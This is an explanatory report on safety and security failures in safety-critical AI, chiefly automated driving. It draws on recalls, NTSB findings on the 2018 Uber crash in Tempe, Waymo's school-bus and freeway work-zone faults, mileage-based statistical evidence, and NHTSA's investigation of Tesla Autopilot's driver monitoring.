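# Security failures in safety-critical AI: automated driving, telemedicine and industrial manufacturing

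## Safety, security and systems whose failure can injure people

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. Nuclear reactors and airliners are the textbook examples, but the list in the US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes train brakes, ventilators, adaptive cruise control and factory robots.

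AI is now part of many of these systems. A car steers itself along a motorway while its owner sits behind the wheel. Software adjusts the insulin dose through the day for a person with diabetes who wears a glucose sensor and a pump, and a clinic monitors the readings remotely. On a production line, a robot arm lifts and welds parts inside a guarded area called a robot cell, which a worker sometimes enters to clear a jam. In each case, a computer's output controls a physical device, and a wrong output can injure someone before anyone has checked it.

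### The loop from sensor to motion

The car, the pump and the robot all run the same control loop. Sensors take a measurement, software uses it to estimate the current situation and choose a response, and a machine carries out that response, which changes the next measurement. A person or a backup system outside the loop is there to step in when something goes wrong.

| Step | Self-steering car | Insulin pump with remote monitoring | Robot cell |
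|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Cameras, radar, sometimes lidar (ranging by laser) | Glucose sensor under the skin | Joint-angle sensors, cameras, a light beam across the entrance |
| Estimate | Position in the lane; other road users and their speed | Glucose level now and shortly ahead | Where the part is; whether a person is inside |
| Decide | Hold the lane, slow down, stop | Raise, cut or suspend the dose | Continue, slow down, stop |
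| Act | Steering and brakes | Pump motor | Arm motors and gripper |
| Watch | The driver, or a backup system in the car | The patient, the clinic, a low-glucose alarm | A separate safety controller that cuts the power |

A failure can start at any of these steps, by accident or through an attack. A radar can break, or an attacker can spoof it by sending a counterfeit signal that it processes as real. At the estimating step, the National Academies give the example of a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. An attacker can also cause errors at this step. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) put a sticker on a stop sign, and a sign-recognition system classified it as the end of a speed limit (*Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, 2022).

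Decisions can go wrong because a programmer writes a bad rule or because an intruder corrupts the data from which a system learns. The JRC warns that over-the-air updates could spread the damage from corrupted data to many vehicles. The acting step can fail when a motor jams or when an intruder bypasses the earlier steps and sends commands directly. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, showed that it could turn a commercial car's steering wheel remotely. The sticker and steering-wheel attacks were both demonstrations by researchers, and nobody was hurt.

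The person monitoring a system can also fail, as when a driver looks at a phone or a patient sleeps through an alarm. An attacker who can silence a medical pump's alarm may not need to tamper with the pump itself and could instead wait for an ordinary fault.

### Who has to react when a car's system fails

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, provides a standard vocabulary for the job of supervising a car's automation. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The part most relevant here defines who must respond when the automation cannot continue.

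At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must be ready to take over at once, without waiting for a warning. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, and Level 2 automates both. SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", but "driver assistance" describes it better because a human has to supervise it at all times.

From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, and SAE calls it an automated driving system. A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must take over when the car requests it, and the car should keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. Some Level 3 cars can also stop safely by themselves in favourable circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee it, so the human remains necessary. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must manage without human help. A Level 4 system works only under stated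 conditions, such as in a mapped city centre, while a Level 5 system has no such limits.

The fallback is the person or mechanism that takes over when the automated system fails or reaches its limits. The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a standstill, that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue.

The levels describe the roles that the design assigns, which may differ from what people do. SAE International points out that a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the driver's role. A car's level therefore doesn't show that anyone was ready to take over. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. It can act in a car that a human is driving normally.

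### Safety and security, failure and attack

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm from any cause. The definition is limited to unacceptable risk because no system is free of risk. The National Academies treat risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting. For example, a test pilot and an airline passenger can reasonably expect different levels of risk.

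Security is protection against people who try to make a system misbehave, stop or leak information. It overlaps with safety when a security failure causes a safety failure, as when an intruder changes an insulin dose. But theft of a patient's records is a security problem that may injure nobody, and a worn brake hose is a safety problem that involves no attacker.

The same distinction applies to events. When a system does not do what people rely on it to do, the event is an attack if somebody intended it and a failure if nobody did. SAE uses "system failure" more narrowly, for a malfunction that stops the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving. This definition excludes brief lapses of Level 1 and 2 features caused by the limits of their design. A car could therefore miss a hazard and crash without a "system failure" in SAE's sense, so the wider, ordinary meaning is more useful.

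Failures and attacks can injure the same person, but they should be treated separately, mainly because frequency means something different for each. An engineer can estimate from past wear how often a radar will break, and can add a spare so that both are very unlikely to break at the same moment. An attacker can choose the worst moment, disable the spare as well, and repeat whatever worked. A calculation that treats the two breakdowns as independent therefore gives no assurance against an attack.

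Counts of past incidents suggest that safety failures are more common than security failures, though the numbers need careful reading. *SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) examined 240 AI incidents from 2014 to 2023, taken from four public databases. It classed 132 as safety incidents, 62 as security incidents and 46 as both. Of the 132 safety incidents, 123 came from a system misbehaving and nine from misuse.

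The safety column leaves out most attacks, because an attack that endangered somebody would normally be placed in the "both" group, where misuse accounts for 21 of the 46 cases. The column is therefore not evidence that attackers rarely hurt anyone. "Misuse" also covers more than attacks. One of the nine safety cases concerns delivery drivers whom a navigation algorithm sent along unsafe routes. Many incidents in the "both" group involve deepfake fraud rather than moving machines.

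The databases rely largely on media reports, which cover cars disproportionately. Of the 132 safety incidents, 76 were automotive, 14 were in health care and six were in manufacturing. These counts probably reflect news coverage at least as much as the actual risk in each sector.

### One symptom, four causes

What drivers call phantom braking shows why the cause of an accident matters. It happens when an automatic emergency braking system brakes although nothing is there. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes these systems as combining sensors and other subsystems to detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes.

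When a car brakes unexpectedly, the danger usually comes from the vehicle behind it. Slides from SAE International define a hazard as a system state that may lead to a loss when combined with the worst outside conditions. A car that stops on an open road fits this definition because another car may be following too closely. Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles in May 2026 because camera software could apply the brakes too early. According to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking*, the company had received 376 reports. Four of them described crashes in which a following vehicle hit the Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. An earlier investigation of the Nissan Rogue began with more than 840 complaints and reports of 14 crashes and five injuries, according to the insurance trade outlet Claims Journal (2019).

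The driver behind has no way of knowing why the car in front stopped. The repair shop needs to know.

Suppose a failing circuit makes a car's radar report an object that does not exist. The software should detect the fault and stop relying on the radar until the faulty part is replaced. SAE's standard describes a similar response for a steering feature. When a camera fails, the feature displays a warning and disengages, and the driver must resume steering immediately.

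An automated driving system can fail even when every part works. For example, camera software may mistake the shadow of a bridge in the evening sun for an obstacle. Replacing the camera would not prevent this mistake. More evening footage in the training data might help, as might a second kind of sensor that does not depend on light. Failing that, the maker can restrict when the system operates. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports that truck drivers have told NHTSA about false braking prompted by shadows, though drivers' accounts do not establish what the software detected.

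A second sensor is plausibly useful, but its value is hard to demonstrate from complaints. Complaints about sudden slowing increased after Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone. CarComplaints.com reports in *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) that complaints also increased after a recall drew attention to the problem, so publicity may explain part of the rise. Incidents fell after software updates, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, and NHTSA closed its investigation, citing the low hazard among its reasons. The incidents occurred under cruise control and driver assistance and did not involve emergency braking.

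The truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because their radar software did not save its settings correctly. The software reverted to a default that placed the radar farther left on the truck than it really was, so the system could treat a slow vehicle in the left lane as if it were in the truck's path. This is a conventional software error that can be explained without reference to a trained model. Dealers fix it by installing corrected software, since a new radar running the old program would have the same fault. Land Line cites eight reports of the problem and no injuries, and Paccar estimates that the defect affects only 0.1 percent of the recalled trucks.

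Tesla had a comparable case in October 2021, when an update led to false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. The company withdrew the update, released a new version and recalled 11,704 cars, as Claims Journal (2021) reported.

The Hyundai recall is harder to classify. Fox Business calls the fault a bug, but *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (CarComplaints.com, 2026) quotes Hyundai's explanation that the camera logic was "conservatively tuned". If so, the program worked as its designers intended, but they chose poorly. A system that brakes on weaker evidence will respond earlier to some real collisions but will also brake more often when there is no danger. Changing the threshold reduces one of these errors and increases the other, so it differs from correcting a mistake in the code.

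An attacker beside the road can transmit a false radar echo that makes a car brake for a vehicle that is not there. Replacing the radar or correcting its settings would not prevent this, because the radar would still detect the echo. The manufacturer has to give the car a way to tell false echoes from real ones, such as checking the radar against a camera. But if the car brakes only when both sensors agree, an attacker who blinds the camera can stop it from braking for a real obstacle.

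None of the recalls and investigations above involved an attacker. The possibility of an attack still changes what evidence an investigator has to preserve, because a car that worked perfectly but received a false signal may show no damage afterwards. Separate standards and regulations cover different causes of failure, although all of them can apply to the same rear-end collision. The National Academies describe one international standard, ISO 26262, for faults in vehicle systems and another, ISO 21448, for systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. A United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity covers deliberate interference.

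### Written programs and trained models

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. One rule might make a car brake when the distance to the object ahead, divided by the closing speed, falls below a set number of seconds. An engineer can read that rule, compare it with a specification and test both sides of the threshold. A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers show it many labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it to reduce its errors on them. The resulting model contains no line that defines what a pedestrian looks like, and no written specification covers what it will do on every input. The National Academies add that good results on the training images do not guarantee good results on new ones, that a model has difficulty recognising when an input is unlike those it was trained on, and that engineers cannot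 find the inputs it will get wrong by inspecting the numbers. Someone can also search for such inputs deliberately, by altering an input until the model gives a wrong answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

The same volume compares the error rates that the two traditions accept. An error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard set of test images, is considered excellent, while safety standards expect some critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because an error on one photograph is not equivalent to a subsystem failure, and a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames. Still, the best image models that the National Academies report, with error rates under 3 percent, are so far from that standard that more training data alone is unlikely to close the gap.

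Real products usually combine trained models with written rules. A trained model may detect the pedestrian and a written rule may decide when to brake, so a fault in either can cause the same stop. Some of the most instructive accidents and attacks involve conventional automation, with no trained model. They are relevant to AI because the control loop is the same and people rely on it in the same way, but they are not evidence of how trained models fail. Each of these cases is labeled "conventional".

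## Why a design flaw weighs more where lives depend on the system

A design flaw is present in every machine built to that design, unlike a fault in a single machine, such as a cracked sensor. The usual argument for taking design flaws especially seriously in safety-critical systems has four premises: the harm is severe and irreversible, there is little time to correct an error, one flaw is present in every copy, and rare flaws escape testing. Each premise is partly true but faces a good objection.

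### The premises and their objections

Severity is the easiest premise to accept, because a death is irreversible, while a shop can refund a customer after a bad recommendation. But severity doesn't single out design flaws, since a burst brake hose can also kill. It makes every mistake more serious, including excessive caution, and it doesn't account for how often deaths occur. If a driverless car with a known flaw still kills fewer people per mile than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road also leads to irreversible deaths.

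Some of these systems leave little time to respond to a fault, while others leave plenty. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres in a second, whereas a wrong insulin setting may take an hour or more to do harm, which leaves time for an alarm and a phone call. Time pressure doesn't explain every flaw, even in cars. Some robotaxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped correctly for school buses but set off again too early, although they could have stayed where they were. Designers also influence how much time is left. Uber's engineers had programmed the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 not to brake for one full second in an emergency.

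A design flaw differs from a broken part most clearly in that every copy of the system has it. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car might have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, and ten almost never fail on the same day. If the cars instead share a flaw that one trigger sets off in all of them at once, no car fails on most days, but on about one day in 1,000 they all do. The average is one failure per day in both cases, but the worst day is far worse when the flaw is shared.

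Real fleets fall between these extremes. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and the regulator NHTSA published. If seven human drivers made the same mistake on the same day, they would be less likely to have made it for the same reason.

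The best reply is that a company can also repair every car at once. Waymo installed a correction for its school-bus fault in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Human drivers share flaws too, such as tiredness and phone use, but nobody can correct them all with an update. This is a strong objection, but it holds only if the company has found the whole cause and the correction works, and Waymo's record on that is mixed.

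A flaw that appears once in ten million miles will probably not show up in one million miles of trials. Engineers can instead stage a rare situation on a test track or simulate it thousands of times, and some of these situations, such as a stopped school bus, are predictable on American roads. But these tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of, and the results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. For the rest, the evidence has to come from driving on the road, which requires a very large number of miles.

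### What miles without a death can prove

Suppose a car has the same unknown chance *r* of a fatal crash in every mile, independent of what happened before. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) for small *r*.

The highest rate *r* that a death-free record leaves plausible is the one at which such a record has a 5 percent chance of occurring. At that rate, *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3. With no failures in *n* miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

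In 2013, the US death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car's death rate is no higher requires about 275 million miles of driving without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109).

Cars that are safer than the benchmark will often fail this test. A car with half the benchmark's death rate passes only about 22 percent of the time, because it will probably have at least one death in 275 million miles. The 5 percent means that a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark passes one time in 20. A single death doesn't prove that a car is worse than the benchmark, but it raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

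Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), which cites NHTSA. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, though a larger fleet would take less time.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that may not hold in real driving. It treats every mile as equally dangerous, so the test miles must resemble the miles to come. A record from dry city streets is weak evidence of safety on a freeway at night. The calculation treats crashes as independent, although a flaw shared by several cars could cause several crashes in a day. It also assumes that the car under test stays the same.

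Software updates break that last assumption. The Waymo release that contained the school-bus fault reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. At 2 million miles a week, vehicles running that release drove about 15 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 20 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the benchmark. On a strict reading, no single release will be driven far enough to demonstrate its safety before the next one replaces it.

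A strict reading is probably too harsh, since most of the code carries over from one release to the next, and some of the evidence should too. It is hard to say how much, because a small change in one part of the software can alter what another part does, and counting the miles driven on earlier releases is no way to detect that.

Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so an injury rate can be estimated reliably after fewer miles than a death rate. But a low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the two rise and fall together, and a car could avoid most minor collisions while handling a few deadly situations badly.

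### Three kinds of fault

Engineers can learn from a death rate that something is wrong, but they need to know the kind of fault to work out what to repair.

Functional safety deals with malfunctions, and ISO 26262 is the main standard for it in road vehicles. The typical malfunction is a broken part, but the standard also covers mistakes in specifying or programming the electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the injury could happen, and how easily the driver or others could still avoid it. The strictness of the requirements therefore depends directly on severity and lack of time, two of the premises above.

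A function can also work as its designers intended and still not be good enough. ISO 21448 covers such cases, for example when camera software mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle. A diagnostic check would find no fault, so engineers have to look for the conditions that trigger the bad behaviour.

When an attacker can exploit a weakness, the attacker controls how often it matters. Suppose a particular arrangement of objects confuses a car, and chance produces it once in a billion miles. A safety engineer might reasonably accept that risk, but someone who discovers the arrangement can set it up every night on the same street. The 3/n bound does not cover this case because it describes only miles driven in ordinary traffic.

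One fault can therefore be a safety problem for years and become a security problem once somebody learns how to trigger it.

### The death in Tempe

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is the clearest example of a function that worked as designed but was not good enough. A modified Volvo XC90 test car, controlled by Uber's experimental automated driving system, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

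The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds detail on the last two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
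| 5.6 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly |
| 1.5 | The system treats her as a stationary object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system now classifies her as a bicycle and calculates that a collision is imminent |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the car begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had detected her in good time, so the failure lay in predicting where she would go.

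Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and the goal typical of its class. For example, it could assign a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as standing still. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. The woman walked across the road for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly had to predict her path without her earlier positions.

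The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist.

This used up most of the available time. A car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. The car would have had to start braking about two seconds before impact, roughly 3.5 seconds after the first detection.

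When Uber's software then detected an emergency, it held off braking for another second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The phantom-braking recalls show that this concern was legitimate, but the delay made the car depend on an operator who had no warning.

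After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. This rule is hard to defend, because a slower impact is less likely to kill. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. Half a second of braking at that rate would slow it by about 10 mph.

Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber deactivated both whenever its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

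That left the operator to prevent the crash. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Such complacency also features in the crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did.

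The operator's inattention contributed to the crash, and the NTSB also found that the pedestrian had crossed unlawfully. But the failure was not only human. Uber had made the operator its main protection in an emergency, so her attention was part of the safety design, and the company did little to check that she was paying attention. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber's other XC90 test cars ran the same software.

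After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact, not prevent it. It also left Volvo's systems switched on. Uber estimated, in a statement to the NTSB, that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, and this fits the timeline.

Nobody attacked the Uber car, but a person who learned which objects it kept reclassifying could have used the same flaw to hide a moving object from the prediction software. The crash involved an experimental system in 2018, so it doesn't show how often commercial robotaxis crash today.

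### Waymo's school-bus fault

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. The company designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. According to its filing with NHTSA, this caused no problem with school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus with flashing lights could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

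Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It finished installing the correction on 17 November and filed the recall in December.

The August release may not explain every incident. Atlanta's school district counted six cases going back to May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, five of the reported incidents came after Waymo assured the district it had issued updates, according to The Robot Report. In one Austin case, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

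CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district knew of a 20th citation by 1 December, after the correction. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and a district spokesman said the company refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

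An incident on 12 January 2026 complicates both accounts. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for an Austin school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

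Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. That supports Waymo's point that human drivers often break this rule, though the evidence comes from one street on one morning. The software correction could not have fixed the whole problem, because Waymo's car stopped and a person then gave it wrong information.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the correction, so the correction had not ended the problem. The cars had not necessarily got worse, because the period after the correction was much longer than the weeks between the faulty release and the correction, and a lower rate could still produce more incidents.

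Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

### Waymo's work-zone fault

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, who called a September school-bus incident an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different". A Waymo engineering director noted that freeway collisions are more severe.

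In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars recognise closures. Seven more incursions followed in the Bay Area on 18 May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the filing with NHTSA, the cars either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

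In the school-bus fault and part of the work-zone fault, the software ranked a sensible rule above something more important. The first rule was to keep out of a bus's way, and the second was to avoid hazards on a freeway. A wrong ranking causes trouble only when two rules conflict, so a car can drive millions of ordinary miles without the error showing up.

The work-zone problem returned in the autumn. Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's article on the next recall filing. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, and Waymo added further restrictions.

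California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a work zone on US Route 101 on 5 November and another that had tried the next day to pass highway-patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

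Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Waymo as saying that service on surface streets continued safely, with more than half a million trips a week.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. The company was still developing the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

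The other recall followed a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car stopped at the officer's signal, but when passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, it drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November. The systems are unrelated, but the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software also lost information it had already gathered and still needed.

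### How a good average and a serious flaw coexist

Waymo usually answers criticism by pointing to its overall crash record. In the latest figures, reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles. In late 2025 it claimed 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates.

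Waymo produces these comparisons itself. It compares crashes over its "rider-only" miles, driven with no human at the wheel, with a benchmark for human drivers. The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. A human average that included more dangerous roads than Waymo uses would make Waymo look better than it is. The figure for serious crashes is less certain than the figure for all injuries because it is based on fewer events.

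NPR, which notes that Google is one of its funders, reported that outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The falling rate doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers, but it shows why raw crash counts mislead. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California by 19 November, but without mileage, that number mostly reflects which company has the most cars on the road.

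An 82 percent reduction means 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have 100. The benchmark would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold to erase that advantage. Waymo's cars are therefore probably safer than human drivers on average in the places and conditions where they have driven, although the exact percentage is less certain. The injury figures also don't establish whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes.

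An average can hide a rare but serious exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100 injury crashes by human drivers happens in a work zone, and that a robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as a human there but 82 percent safer everywhere else. Over the same amount of driving in which humans have 100 injury crashes, the robotaxi would have 10 in work zones and about 18 elsewhere, or 72 percent fewer in total. Road workers would face ten times the danger even though passengers and most pedestrians would be much safer.

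Waymo's real faults are even harder to see in its crash statistics. The school-bus citations and the autumn incursions into closed lanes involved no collisions, so they don't raise its injury rate. Whether anyone got hurt depended partly on where a child or a worker was standing. Waymo had also driven more than 100 million miles before it offered freeway rides to the public, and those miles are poor evidence of how its cars handle freeway work zones.

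The crash record is a reason to let the cars keep driving where they have driven safely, but not to leave a known fault on the road while engineers look for the cause. California's order is consistent with both points, since it closed the freeways to driverless Waymo cars and left the surface streets open.

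## When a driver or pilot has to take over

The operator in the Tempe test car was there to catch the software's mistakes. Anyone who uses driver assistance has the same job, and so do airline pilots for much of a flight. Manufacturers argue that imperfect automation is safe enough to sell because an attentive person will step in when it makes a mistake.

The argument assumes that the person is watching, gets a warning in time, understands the situation and can override the machine. Watching and warnings can partly replace each other, since a watchful driver may not need an alert and a good alert can regain the attention of a driver who has looked away. In either case, the driver must still understand the situation and have working controls.

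Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver is watching in 80 percent of dangerous moments and that an alert regains the driver's attention in half of the rest. The driver is then paying attention in 90 percent of them. If the driver understands the problem nine times in ten and the controls respond 95 percent of the time, the driver intervenes successfully in about 77 percent of dangerous moments. This is much better than having no supervisor, but it still leaves nearly a quarter of them without a successful intervention.

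### Watching a machine that usually works

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, described the difficulty of monitoring an automatic system and taking over from it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She also wrote that people who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it, although they tend to have to take over when the process is difficult to control.

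Driving on a motorway is less monotonous than watching a dial, so half an hour is not a limit on how long drivers can stay alert. But staying alert gets harder as automation improves, because a system that errs once a year, rather than every ten minutes, gives its user almost no reason to pay attention.

US crash records fit this account. NHTSA's investigation EA22002 examined Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside about half of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver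 would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. Only eight drivers had less than two seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all.

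In March 2023, a Tesla Model Y traveling at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

Most of these drivers were meeting Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement when they crashed, and they had not tricked the car's checks to do so. The criteria therefore measured something other than attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak driver checks with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it, and that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

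The investigation is strong evidence of how supervision fails, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out drivers who looked up and braked in time to avoid a crash. NHTSA also could not establish a reliable crash rate, partly because Tesla's cars mostly sent data only about crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that US police record.

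### The recall and the crashes after it

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. An update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. By January 2026, Tesla had installed it on 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

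The update was installed on nearly every car, but NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, in April 2024 to examine whether it worked, the same day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a recorded injury. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that the agency also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

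The count of twenty crashes among two million cars doesn't show whether the update reduced the risk, because it doesn't account for miles driven. The test with the covered camera is more informative because it found a condition in which the new warnings came no sooner than the old ones. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline listed no outcome for the query.

Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with the cabin camera. This is a better idea than sensing small pulls on the steering wheel, which some drivers have fooled by hanging a weight on the wheel. But according to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual excludes using the camera this way in poor light, when it is covered, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Some owners have also reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

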